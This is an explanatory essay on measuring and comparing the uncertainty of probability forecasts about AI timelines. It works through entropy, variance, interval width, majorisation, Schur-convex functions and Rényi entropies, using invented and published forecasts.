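# Comparing the uncertainty of AI forecasts without choosing a single uncertainty measure

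## Why two measures of uncertainty can rank the same forecasts differently

A probability forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) might cover how well AI systems will do on a test, or when they will first manage a certain kind of work. Two forecasts of the same thing can differ both in which outcomes they favour and in how uncertain they are. A forecast that gives 97% to one outcome has little uncertainty, while one that gives 25% to each of four outcomes is as uncertain as possible. Most forecasts lie between these extremes, where it is often unclear which of two is more uncertain, because statisticians have several accepted measures of uncertainty that do not always agree.

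One response is to pick a measure and accept its rankings. Another is to call one forecast more uncertain than another only when every measure in a stated family agrees, and otherwise leave the pair unranked.

Forecasts of dates are often divided into periods. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, into US presidential terms. The forecast is for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later.

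An invented case with rounder numbers is easier to work with. Suppose that a milestone will arrive in one of four periods, each four years long, and that three forecasters, A, B and C, give these probabilities:

| Forecast | 2027–2030 | 2031–2034 | 2035–2038 | 2039–2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

### Four measures

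An uncertainty measure turns a forecast into one number. The simplest measure is the forecast's largest single probability, which is 0.50 for A. If A's probabilities are right, someone who picks the most likely period in advance has a 50% chance of being correct. A larger value means less uncertainty.

Entropy takes in the whole list. Each outcome with probability *p* gets a surprise value of log₂(1/*p*), in units called bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, about 4.3 bits for one in twenty. The entropy is the average surprise, weighted by the probabilities themselves:

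*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

For A this comes to 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.74 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 1.65 bits. With four outcomes, entropy ranges from 0 bits when one outcome is certain to 2 bits when all four are equally likely. *Majorisation as a Theory for Uncertainty* (Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes entropy as the resources needed to send the information that would remove the uncertainty. For example, someone who tries to find out the outcome by asking "was it the first period?", then "the second?", then "the third?" needs 1.7 yes-or-no questions on average if A's probabilities are right, and no scheme of questions can bring that average below the entropy.

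Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so every outcome must have a number. With the periods numbered 1 to 4, A has a mean of 1.75 and a variance of 0.79. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.89 of a period, or about three and a half years.

Another way to measure uncertainty is by the width, in years, of the 80% interval. This interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of having arrived to the date by which that chance reaches 90%. In the Forethought essay, Ord says he thinks the interval is a decent way to express the range of dates someone finds credible. To find the two dates for A, we have to assume how the probability is spread within each period. If it is spread evenly, A reaches 10% after 0.8 years and 90% after 10.7 years, so the interval is 9.9 years wide.

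The same sums for B and C complete the picture:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| Variance (squared periods) | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Width of the 80% interval (years) | 9.9 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Largest single probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

B is the most uncertain forecast by every measure in the table. Entropy, variance and interval width rank A as more uncertain than C, but the largest probability ranks C as more uncertain than A.

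### Where the disagreement comes from

Two steps turn A into C. The first moves 0.10 from the third period to the second, which gives (0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05). This lowers the entropy from 1.65 to 1.46 bits and leaves the largest probability at 0.50. The second step moves 0.05 from the first period to the second, which lowers the largest probability to 0.45. It raises the entropy by less than 0.01 bits, because evening out two probabilities that were already close barely changes it. Overall, C is less uncertain than A by entropy but more uncertain by largest probability, which only the second step changes.

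Both results are valid, because which forecast is more uncertain depends on how it will be used. Someone who can name only one period has a 50% chance of being right if forecast A is correct and a 45% chance if forecast C is correct. With two guesses, the chances rise to 80% for A and 90% for C.

Small probabilities can also make two measures rank forecasts differently. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) tabulates scores for several four-outcome forecasts. One splits the probability evenly between two outcomes and has an entropy of 1 bit. Another gives 68% to one outcome, 27% to a second and 5% to a third, and has a higher entropy of about 1.1 bits. The third outcome contributes about a fifth of that total. Ranking the two forecasts by the probability of their most likely outcome would reverse the order, making the second forecast the less uncertain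 one.

Entropy and variance agree about A, B and C only because C's two large probabilities are in adjacent periods. Suppose C's author instead expects the milestone very soon or very late, and writes (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45). The entropy is still 1.47 bits, the lowest of the three, because it depends only on the probabilities, not on which periods they belong to. The variance is now 2.05, more than twice B's, and the 80% interval has grown to about 14 years. Syrjänen's table includes a starker example. One forecast puts 16% on the first outcome and 84% on the last, while another spreads its probability almost evenly over all four. Both have a variance of about 1.2, but their entropies are 0.63 and 2.00 bits, respectively.

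*Ordering univariate distributions by entropy and variance* (Ebrahimi, Maasoumi and Soofi, 1999) states that no universal relation holds between the rankings that entropy and variance give. Within some families of distributions, the two rankings always agree. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) shows that for the exponential and the Laplace distribution, two standard shapes with a single peak, entropy equals the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant, so a larger variance always means a larger entropy. This does not always hold for distributions with several peaks. The same overview suggests that variance may be the more informative measure when the order of the outcomes has a meaning.

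For dates, the distance between outcomes matters. A planner who prepared for 2028 is worse off if the milestone comes in 2040 than if it comes in 2032, but entropy doesn't reflect this difference because it treats the two dates only as separate periods. For a question like which company will reach a milestone first, distance has no meaning, so neither does variance. Some AI forecasts fall in between. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with the technologies of a century, 24% that it will rank with those of a millennium and 11% that it will be the technology of an epoch. These levels have an order, but calculating a variance would also require assuming that the steps between them are equally large, which is hard to defend. Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential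 term has an entropy of about 1.92 bits, close to the maximum, but its variance can't be calculated until someone decides how far "later" extends.

### Calibration and sharpness

All these measures depend only on the forecast and ignore what happened afterwards, so a low score doesn't prove that a forecast is good. Forecasters distinguish calibration from sharpness. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecaster as calibrated if events with a stated probability *p* happen with relative frequency *p*, so that about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance happen. Calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events, so it can't be judged from a single forecast. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) advises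 forecasters to be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

In the sense used so far, a more uncertain forecast is a less sharp one, so the problems with measuring one also apply to the other. The 2004 definition of a sharp method is based on the average length of its prediction intervals. Syrjänen notes that others use entropy or variance, and cites a remark by Gneiting and co-authors about the "notorious notion of sharpness".

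The ambiguity matters when someone claims that uncertainty has changed. Suppose a forecaster publishes A in the spring and C in the autumn, and comments that "uncertainty about this milestone has fallen." Entropy has fallen by 0.18 bits, and the 80% interval has shrunk by nearly three years. But uncertainty has risen as measured by the largest probability, because the forecaster's best single guess is now more likely to be wrong. A reader who sees only the comment cannot tell which measure the forecaster means.

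Published comments about forecast uncertainty often don't name a measure. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an August post on when AI will automate coding, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their dates had hardly moved but that they "feel somewhat more confident", which they put down to better modelling and evidence. They may have meant that they trusted the model more, which could be true even if the forecast was as wide as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since moved to earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A commenter in the *broad timelines* discussion of Ord's essay was more specific. The commenter saw "even more uncertainty" in forecasts of superintelligence and gave the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which was 168 years for one forecaster and 137 for another. Those figures support a claim about interval width, but a comparison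 using entropy could give a different result.

### Total and partial orders

Any single measure of uncertainty puts all forecasts in one line, since for any two, either one has the higher score or they tie. This kind of ranking is called a total order. A partial order also requires that if P ranks above Q and Q above R, then P ranks above R, but it may leave some pairs unranked. These pairs are called incomparable. For example, suitcases can be ranked by whether one fits inside another. A cabin bag fits inside a trunk, so that pair is ranked, but a long flat case and a short deep one are incomparable if neither fits inside the other.

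A family of measures yields a partial order in the same way. Under the four measures in the table, one forecast is more uncertain than another if at least one measure ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. B is then more uncertain than both A and C, while A and C are incomparable. Adding a fifth measure might make B incomparable with A or C, but it could not make B less uncertain than either.

Two forecasts can be incomparable without being equally uncertain. A fourth forecast, (0.52, 0.30, 0.14, 0.04), is less uncertain than A on all four measures. Like A, it is incomparable with C, because its higher entropy (1.59 bits against 1.47) makes it more uncertain than C, while its higher largest probability makes it less uncertain. If incomparable forecasts were equally uncertain, A and the fourth forecast would both be as uncertain as C, and so as uncertain as each other, but the fourth forecast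 is less uncertain than A.

There is an objection to all this: somebody still has to choose the family. With only entropy and the largest probability in it, the soon-or-late version of C is less uncertain than B. Put variance in as well and the two become incomparable. A partial order therefore does not get rid of judgement. It does make the judgement easier to defend, because "distance between dates matters" or "distance does not matter" is a position that people can argue about on its merits, and it settles which measures belong in the family before anyone has seen the scores. For lists of outcomes where distance does not matter, the standard choice is majorisation, an order that the mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya first established and that, as Volodina and colleagues explain, amounts to the agreement of a whole class of entropies at once. (Strictly it is a preorder, as *Majorization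 precursors to supermodularity and subadditivity on the majorization lattice* (2026) points out, because two different forecasts, such as C and its soon-or-late version, can tie.)

Specialists disagree about how serious a drawback it is that majorisation leaves some pairs of forecasts unranked. *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* (2022) lists this as a downside and notes that entropy, conveniently, can compare any two distributions over the same outcomes. Volodina and colleagues do not consider it a shortcoming. They argue that to call one of two incomparable forecasts more uncertain, one would have to specify in what way it is, and could then pick a measure that fits. *Majorization Formulation of Uncertainty in Quantum Mechanics* (2010) goes further and holds that ranking all distributions by entropy, though simpler, gives less information, because entropy averages out the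 detail of the probabilities.

Whether an order can replace a single measure depends on the task. Plotting a forecast's uncertainty month by month requires a number for every month, so an order that leaves some months unranked is of little use. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the autumn forecast is more uncertain than the spring one loses less. If the forecast went from B to C, it did not become more uncertain on any measure in the table, so the forecaster doesn't need to name one. If it went from A to C, a single measure would still give an answer, but another equally well-justified measure would give the opposite answer.

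## Majorisation: comparing forecasts over a list of outcomes

Majorisation is a test for two forecasts over the same list of outcomes. Sort each forecast's probabilities from largest to smallest, add them up one at a time, and note every running total. Then compare the totals position by position. If one forecast's totals are at least as high as the other's all the way along, it majorises the other and is the less uncertain of the two. In symbols, with both lists sorted and *n* outcomes, *p* majorises *q* if

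*p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ≥ *q*₁ + … + *q*ₖ for every *k* from 1 to *n* − 1.

The last totals need no comparison, because both equal one. If all the other totals are equal too, the forecasts tie.

The invented forecasts A, B and C have these totals:

| Forecast | Likeliest period | Two likeliest | Three likeliest | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
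| C | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A and C both majorise B, because their running totals are higher than B's at every position before the last. A and C are incomparable, because neither majorises the other. A's total is higher for the most likely period (0.50 against 0.45), but C's is higher for the two most likely periods combined (0.90 against 0.80).

Plotting the running totals gives a concentration curve, which rises steeply at first and then levels off. It is closely related to the Lorenz curve used in economics, and *Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (2026) describes majorisation as a point-by-point comparison of such curves. One forecast majorises another if its curve never runs below the other's. The curves of A and C cross, so neither forecast majorises the other.

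The test also works on a real forecast. Kokotajlo's probabilities by presidential term, sorted from largest to smallest, are 0.35, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.13, with running totals of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.87. B's totals are higher at all three positions, so B majorises Kokotajlo's forecast. A and C majorise B, so they also majorise Kokotajlo's forecast.

The *k*th running total is also the chance of guessing the outcome within *k* guesses, using the best strategy of naming the *k* most likely outcomes. *What is Entropy?* (Brandsen, Geng and Gour, 2021) builds the order from this idea. A player chooses between two loaded dice and then tries to guess the roll, with a number of guesses that the host may draw at random. One die majorises the other exactly when it gives at least as good a chance of winning under every rule the host could use to set the number of guesses. When neither die majorises the other,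 the better choice depends on the rule, as it did for A and C with one and two guesses.

### Yes-or-no forecasts, and why three outcomes are harder

A yes-or-no forecast has only two probabilities, so majorisation only needs to compare the larger one in each forecast. A 20% forecast that a milestone will arrive by 2030 is less uncertain than a 70% forecast, because its larger probability is 0.80 (for "no") rather than 0.70. Forecasts of 30% and 70% tie. Majorisation therefore ranks any two yes-or-no forecasts, and *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* notes that entropy ranks them in the same way. Variance does too, if "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. It equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of "yes", and shrinks as *p* moves away from one half.

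With three outcomes there are two totals to compare: the largest probability, and the sum of the two largest, which is one minus the smallest. So *p* majorises *q* if its largest probability is at least as large as *q*'s and its smallest is no larger than *q*'s. If one forecast has both the larger maximum and the larger minimum, neither majorises the other. *Uncertainty and entropies of classical channels* (Nateeboon, 2025) gives an example that amounts to (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). If the question were which of three companies will reach a milestone first, the first forecast would have a clear favourite and two equal outsiders, while the second would have two front-runners and a company with little chance. The first forecast gives a single guess a better chance of being right (0.70 against 0.50), but the second gives a pair of guesses a better chance of including the winner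 (0.95 against 0.85).

Physicists have met the same pattern in gases. *Majorization requires infinitely many second laws* retells an example from the physicist Mead, in which walls divide a box into three compartments. Half of the molecules are in one compartment, half are in the next, and the third is empty. Could the gas, once someone removes the walls, drift into a state with two-thirds of the molecules in one compartment and a sixth in each of the others? Entropy would go up, from 1 bit to about 1.25 bits, so a rule that permits every rise in entropy would permit the change. But diffusion evens out concentrations, and here one compartment would become more crowded than any was before. Majorisation rules the change out, because the two states are incomparable. (The paper adds that majorisation isn't a perfect model of diffusion either.)

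### Transfers from likelier to less likely outcomes

The running totals show whether one forecast majorises another, but an equivalent condition makes it easier to see why the majorising forecast should count as less uncertain. In a transfer, a forecaster moves some probability from a likelier outcome to a less likely one, up to the gap between their probabilities. Moving half the gap makes the two outcomes equally likely, and moving the whole gap swaps their probabilities. A forecast *p* majorises *q* exactly when a series of transfers can turn *p* into *q*.

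Two transfers of 0.05 turn A into B:

| Step | 2027–2030 | 2031–2034 | 2035–2038 | 2039–2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Move 0.05 from the first period to the third | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Move 0.05 from the first period to the fourth, which gives B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A transfer can't raise a running total because it takes probability from an outcome higher up the sorted list and gives it to one lower down, so the combined probability of the top *k* outcomes either falls or stays the same. Conversely, if each of *p*'s running totals is at least as large as *q*'s, transfers can always turn *p* into *q*, and Nateeboon gives a procedure for doing so. With both forecasts sorted, the procedure finds the last position where *p* has more than *q* and the next position after it where *p* has less. It moves probability from the first of these to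 the second until one of them matches *q*, then repeats. Each transfer makes at least one more position match *q* permanently, so *n* outcomes need at most *n* − 1 transfers. For A and B, the procedure produces the two steps in the table. For C and B, it moves 0.15 from the second period to the third and then 0.05 from the first to the fourth.

Transfers also explain why A and C are incomparable. Of the two steps that turned A into C earlier, moving probability from the first period to the second was a transfer, but moving it from the third to the second was the reverse of one. No series of transfers can turn A into C or C into A.

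### Shuffled labels

Suppose a reader receives forecast A from an unreliable clerk. One time in seven the clerk swaps the labels of the first and third periods, and one time in nine those of the first and fourth. The rest of the time (47 times in 63) the labels are right. A reader who knows these rates but can't tell whether a swap has happened should average over the possibilities. For the first period that gives 47/63 × 0.50 + 1/7 × 0.15 + 1/9 × 0.05, or 0.40. The other periods come to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, so the reader ends up with forecast B.

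The weights for all four periods fit into a grid of numbers, or matrix:

| | A's 1st | A's 2nd | A's 3rd | A's 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B's 1st** | 47/63 | 0 | 9/63 | 7/63 |
| **B's 2nd** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B's 3rd** | 9/63 | 0 | 54/63 | 0 |
| **B's 4th** | 7/63 | 0 | 0 | 56/63 |

The matrix has no negative entries, and every row and column adds up to one. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic. The rows add up to one because each new probability is a weighted average of the old ones, and the columns do because all of each old probability goes into the new ones. One can prove that *p* majorises *q* exactly when some doubly stochastic matrix turns *p* into *q*. There is usually more than one such matrix. For example, carrying out the two transfers in turn gives a different matrix that also turns A into B.

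Nateeboon gives two reasons to accept doubly stochastic matrices as the operations that never reduce uncertainty. The first is that swapping labels at random can't make a forecast less uncertain. The second starts from the uniform forecast, which gives every outcome the same probability and is as uncertain as a forecast can be. An operation that never reduces uncertainty must leave this forecast unchanged. Among the matrices that turn forecasts into forecasts, the ones that do so are exactly the doubly stochastic ones. Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1946 that every doubly stochastic matrix is a mixture of relabellings, so both reasons lead to the same set of matrices.

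The condition also has a geometric form. Four probabilities can appear in 24 different orders, so A has 24 relabelled versions. The weighted averages of these versions form their convex hull, a solid with the 24 versions at its corners. A majorises exactly the forecasts in this solid. With three outcomes, the solid becomes a flat hexagon centred on the uniform forecast. A forecast inside another's hexagon is at least as uncertain as the other, and two forecasts are incomparable when each lies outside the other's hexagon. *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis* (2007) credits this geometric form to the mathematician Richard Rado.

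### Sums of convex functions

The remaining condition connects majorisation to familiar measures of uncertainty. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards or runs straight, so that its slope never falls from left to right. Squaring is an example. Take any continuous convex function φ, apply it to each probability and add up the results. If *p* majorises *q*, then

φ(*p*₁) + … + φ(*p*ₙ) ≥ φ(*q*₁) + … + φ(*q*ₙ),

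whichever φ one chose. With squares, A's sum is 0.365 and B's is 0.30. With φ(*x*) = *x* log₂ *x*, the sum is entropy with a minus sign, so the inequality means that B has at least as much entropy as A.

This follows from what happens in a single transfer, which lowers the probability of the likelier outcome by some amount δ and raises that of the less likely one by δ. Because φ gets steeper to the right, the drop at the higher probability lowers the sum at least as much as the rise at the lower one raises it. In the transfer from A's first period to its third, for example, the square of the first probability falls from 0.2500 to 0.2025, a loss of 0.0475, while the square of the third rises from 0.0225 to 0.0400, a gain of 0.0175. Since no single transfer can raise the sum, a series of them can't either.

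Conversely, if the inequality holds for every convex φ, then *p* majorises *q*. The proof only needs functions φ that give the amount by which a probability exceeds a threshold *t*, or zero if it doesn't. Adding these amounts over all outcomes gives the forecast's excess. A forecast's *k* largest probabilities add up to at most *k* times *t* plus its excess, and to exactly that when *t* is its *k*th largest probability. Suppose *t* is *p*'s *k*th largest probability. Since the inequality makes *p*'s excess at least as great as *q*'s, *p*'s *k*th running total must be at least as high as *q*'s.

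So for any incomparable pair of forecasts, there are two convex functions that rank the pair in opposite orders. For A and C, these can be the excess above 0.45, which is larger for A (0.05 against 0), and the excess above 0.30, which is larger for C (0.30 against 0.20).

### Measures that never contradict the order

Some measures that are not sums of convex functions also agree with majorisation. A function *f* of a forecast is Schur-convex if *f*(*p*) ≥ *f*(*q*) whenever *p* majorises *q*, so it never decreases as a forecast becomes more concentrated. It is Schur-concave if its negative is Schur-convex. Entropy is Schur-concave, and the largest probability is Schur-convex because it is the first running total.

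A function of either kind must be symmetric, because a forecast and its relabelled version majorise each other. Symmetric means that relabelling the outcomes doesn't change the function's value. Variance and the 80% interval don't meet this requirement, since both changed when C became its soon-or-late version.

Symmetry alone isn't enough. For a symmetric function with continuous derivatives, there is a simple test, the Schur–Ostrowski criterion. The function is Schur-convex if and only if, for every forecast and every two outcomes *i* and *j*,

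(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)(∂*f*/∂*p*ᵢ − ∂*f*/∂*p*ⱼ) ≥ 0.

The difference between the derivatives is the rate at which *f* falls when a little probability moves from *i* to *j*, so the criterion requires every tiny transfer from a more likely outcome to a less likely one to lower *f* or leave it unchanged. For the sum of squares, the derivatives are 2*p*ᵢ and 2*p*ⱼ, and the product is 2(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ)², which is never negative. Every symmetric convex function is Schur-convex, but some Schur-convex functions, such as the logarithm of the largest probability, are not convex.

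Hack (2023) points out in *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* that no single function, including entropy, can faithfully reproduce the majorisation order, because it would also rank the pairs that majorisation leaves incomparable.

### From incomes to uncertainty

Majorisation began as a way to compare distributions of wealth. In 1905 the American economist Max Lorenz introduced what is now called the Lorenz curve to show how unevenly a population's wealth is spread. In 1920 the British economist Hugh Dalton argued that a measure of inequality should fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one without the two changing places. Economists call this a Pigou–Dalton transfer. The same kind of transfer turned A into B, but it moved probability instead of money.

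Mathematicians came to the same inequalities through algebra. Robert Muirhead used them for whole numbers at about the same time as Lorenz. In 1923 Issai Schur, while looking for an inequality about determinants, studied averaging by matrices in which each row and column adds up to one. According to *Contributions of Issai Schur to Analysis*, Schur also showed that the derivative condition is necessary for a function to be Schur-convex, and Alexander Ostrowski later proved that it is also sufficient for symmetric functions. The name "majorization" comes from *Inequalities*, the 1934 book by G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya, which connected the running totals to the matrices and the convex sums.

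Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, describes that earlier book as "all meat and no gravy" and says that only a few researchers took up the subject from it. Others kept reinventing the order without knowing of each other. In Arnold's account, this changed in 1979, when Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin gathered the scattered results in a single volume. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Majorization ordering* lists dominance ordering, mixing ordering and specialization ordering among the order's names.

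One root of its use for uncertainty is the work of the statistician Birnbaum, who in 1948 compared distributions by their "peakedness", the amount of probability within each distance of a chosen centre. Dubois and Hüllermeier (2006), in *Comparing Probability Measures Using Possibility Theory*, adapted this idea by adding up the probability of the most likely outcomes instead of the nearest ones, which gives majorisation. They were surprised that people who work on uncertainty knew many entropy formulas but hardly knew majorisation, the ordering that underlies them.

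Their paper also links the order to possibility theory, which grades each outcome by how unsurprising it would be, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (no surprise). An outcome's grade is its own probability plus the probabilities of all less likely outcomes. A's periods then get 1, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, and B's get 1, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. In possibility theory, a description with lower grades throughout is more informative because it excludes more. A's grades are never higher than B's, so A is more informative. C's grades are 1, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.05, which are higher than A's in one place and lower in another, so A and C can't be ranked. Comparing grades gives the same results as comparing running totals, since each grade is one minus the total before it. Dubois and Hüllermeier suggest that agreement with this order could be a minimum requirement for any measure of dispersion.

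Dubois and Hüllermeier also had a practical reason to doubt single measures. Programs that learn to classify examples often grow a decision tree, a sequence of questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the class. Most such programs measure that uncertainty by entropy, which rates (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) as less uncertain than (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), although the two distributions are incomparable under majorisation. Dubois and Hüllermeier see no obvious reason for entropy's ranking, and they cite experiments in which entropy did neither better nor worse than other measures.

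Volodina and colleagues make the broadest case, arguing from two properties that majorisation is a theory of uncertainty in its own right. The order is "dimension-free", so a forecast about several things at once, such as the year of a milestone and the company that reaches it, becomes one sorted list like any other. It is also "geometry-free", meaning that it doesn't depend on where the outcomes lie or how far apart they are. This is a drawback for dates. One of Dubois and Hüllermeier's examples has six numbered outcomes and two forecasts, one that peaks in the middle and one with most of its probability at the two ends. The second majorises the first, although its variance is nearly three times as large.

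Researchers in other fields continue to use the order. *100±Δt Years of Quantum Uncertainty* (2026) presents it as a tool for analysing uncertainty in quantum physics. In machine learning, *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026) studies the focal loss, a training objective that puts less weight on examples a model already handles well. Earlier experiments had found that this objective tends to produce predictions with higher entropy, which helps against overconfidence. The paper proves that if no outcome's true probability is too small, the true distribution majorises the prediction that is optimal under this objective. That prediction is therefore at least as uncertain as the true distribution by every Schur-concave measure, so the result does not depend on choosing entropy.

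### Splitting and merging outcomes

The choice of outcomes to list can change the result of a comparison. *Bounds on the Entropy of a Function of a Random Variable* (Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro, 2017) proves that merging some of the outcomes in a single forecast always produces a forecast that majorises the original. This is because the *k* most likely original outcomes fall within at most *k* merged ones, which together have at least as much probability. To compare lists of different lengths, we add zeros to the shorter one, since an impossible outcome adds no uncertainty.

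Splitting has the opposite effect. If A's author divides each four-year period evenly into single years, the version with four periods majorises the version with sixteen years, though the author's beliefs have not changed. A comparison is therefore informative only when both forecasts use the same list. This also limits what the test showed about Kokotajlo's forecast. That forecast has four outcomes, as B does, but one of them, "later", has no end date. Splitting "later" into separate terms would make the forecast even more uncertain, while merging terms would make it less uncertain.

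When two forecasters use the same list of periods and both split those periods, the ranking of their forecasts depends on how they do it. If they divide every period in the same proportions, the ranking stays the same. Brandsen and colleagues show this with dice, proving that rolling the same extra, independent die alongside each of two dice never changes the order between them. *Efficient Approximate Minimum Entropy Coupling of Multiple Probability Distributions* (2020) gives another case in which the ranking is guaranteed. If two forecasters agree on the probability of each period, but the first's forecast over the years majorises the second's within every period, then the first's full list of years majorises the second's.

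Uneven splitting is riskier. Suppose A and B divide only the first period into single years, because the near future is of most interest, and spread its probability evenly over those years. A then has four years at 0.125 each and three longer periods at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. B has four years at 0.10 each and longer periods at 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The most likely outcome now has probability 0.30 in both. The two most likely outcomes total 0.45 in A and 0.50 in B, but the five most likely total 0.825 in A and 0.80 in B. A majorised B before the split, but the two are now incomparable.

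Merging outcomes can even reverse a ranking. Suppose we keep the first period and merge the other three, so that the question becomes whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2030. The probability that it will is 50% in forecast A, 45% in C and 40% in B. Majorisation can rank any set of yes-or-no forecasts by their larger probability, which is 0.50 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.60 for B. B is therefore the least uncertain of the three on this question, although it was the most uncertain about which period the milestone will fall in.

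## What entropies and other single measures keep of the order

The entropies and the sharpness score below never reverse a ranking given by majorisation, so they can rank two forecasts in opposite orders only when majorisation leaves that pair unranked. How a measure ranks such a pair depends on which probabilities it weights most.

### Two families of entropies

The entropy used so far is Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It belongs to two larger families, each with an adjustable number α called the order. The Rényi entropy of order α is

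*H*(α) = log₂(Σ *p*ᵅ) / (1 − α)

and the Tsallis entropy of order α is

*T*(α) = (1 − Σ *p*ᵅ) / (α − 1).

Both formulas are undefined at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 they approach Shannon entropy, in bits for Rényi and with natural logarithms for Tsallis. At order 0, Rényi entropy is the logarithm of the number of outcomes with nonzero probability, which is 2 bits for each of A, B and C. At order 2, the sum Σ *p*² is the chance that two independent draws from the forecast give the same outcome. As the order grows without limit, Rényi entropy approaches log₂(1/*p*), which depends only on *p*, the probability of the most likely outcome. *Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* notes that both families are Schur-concave at every order from 0 upwards.

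The order sets how much each outcome counts. For forecast A, the four periods contribute these shares of the sum Σ *p*ᵅ:

| Order | Period with 0.50 | Period with 0.30 | Period with 0.15 | Period with 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| ½ | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

At order 1 the shares are the probabilities, which Shannon entropy uses as weights to average the surprise. Lower orders give rare outcomes more weight, and by order 5 almost nothing matters except the most likely outcome.

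Rényi and Tsallis entropies of the same order always rank forecasts the same way, because both depend on the forecast only through Σ *p*ᵅ. They differ in scale and in how they combine uncertainty when a forecast covers several questions.

### A score based on ranks

Syrjänen's sharpness score weighs an outcome by its rank instead of by the size of its probability. With the *n* probabilities sorted from smallest to largest, so that *p*₁ is now the smallest, the score is

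*S* = Σ *p*ⱼ (2*j* − *n* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

For four outcomes, the weights are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. Forecast A scores 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.50, B scores 0.33 and C scores 0.53. The score ranges from 0 for the uniform forecast to 1 for certainty. It is a rescaled Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

Syrjänen starts from forecasts that rule out some outcomes and split the probability evenly over the rest. The forecast (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) rules out two of four outcomes, and at most three can be ruled out, so it should score two thirds. Its distance from the uniform forecast, suitably scaled, is also two thirds, but (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75) gets the same value even though it is more concentrated. The rank-based score gives the second forecast 0.83.

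The score *S* is related to majorisation because it equals twice the average of the running totals, minus one. The average leaves out the last total, which is always one. A's totals of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 average 0.75, so its score is 0.50. That 0.75 is also the chance of winning a guessing game in which the host picks the number of guesses allowed (one, two or three) at random with equal probability.

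One forecast can have both higher entropy and higher sharpness than another, as the two forecasts from Syrjänen's table compared earlier show. The even split, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 1.000 bit and a sharpness of 0.667, while (0, 0.05, 0.27, 0.68) has 1.105 bits and 0.753. Moving the second forecast's 5% to its most likely outcome would lower its entropy to 0.84 bits, well below that of the even split, but raise its sharpness only to 0.82. Syrjänen attributes this to entropy being more sensitive to low-probability outcomes. The two original forecasts are incomparable under majorisation, because the second gives a higher chance of being right with one guess (0.68 against 0.50) but a lower chance with two (0.95 against 1.00). Syrjänen recommends using sharpness alongside entropy, not as a replacement for it.

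### Plotting Rényi entropy against its order

Instead of choosing an order, an analyst can calculate Rényi entropy at many orders and plot the results as a curve, or Rényi profile. These are some points on the profiles of A, B and C, in bits:

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| ½ | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1.65 | 1.85 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 1.74 | 1.29 |
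| 5 | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.46 | 1.17 |
| Infinite | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.15 |

A forecast's profile is flat if the forecast spreads its probability evenly over some of the outcomes. Otherwise it slopes downwards, and it is steeper when the forecast combines a strong favourite with many unlikely alternatives.

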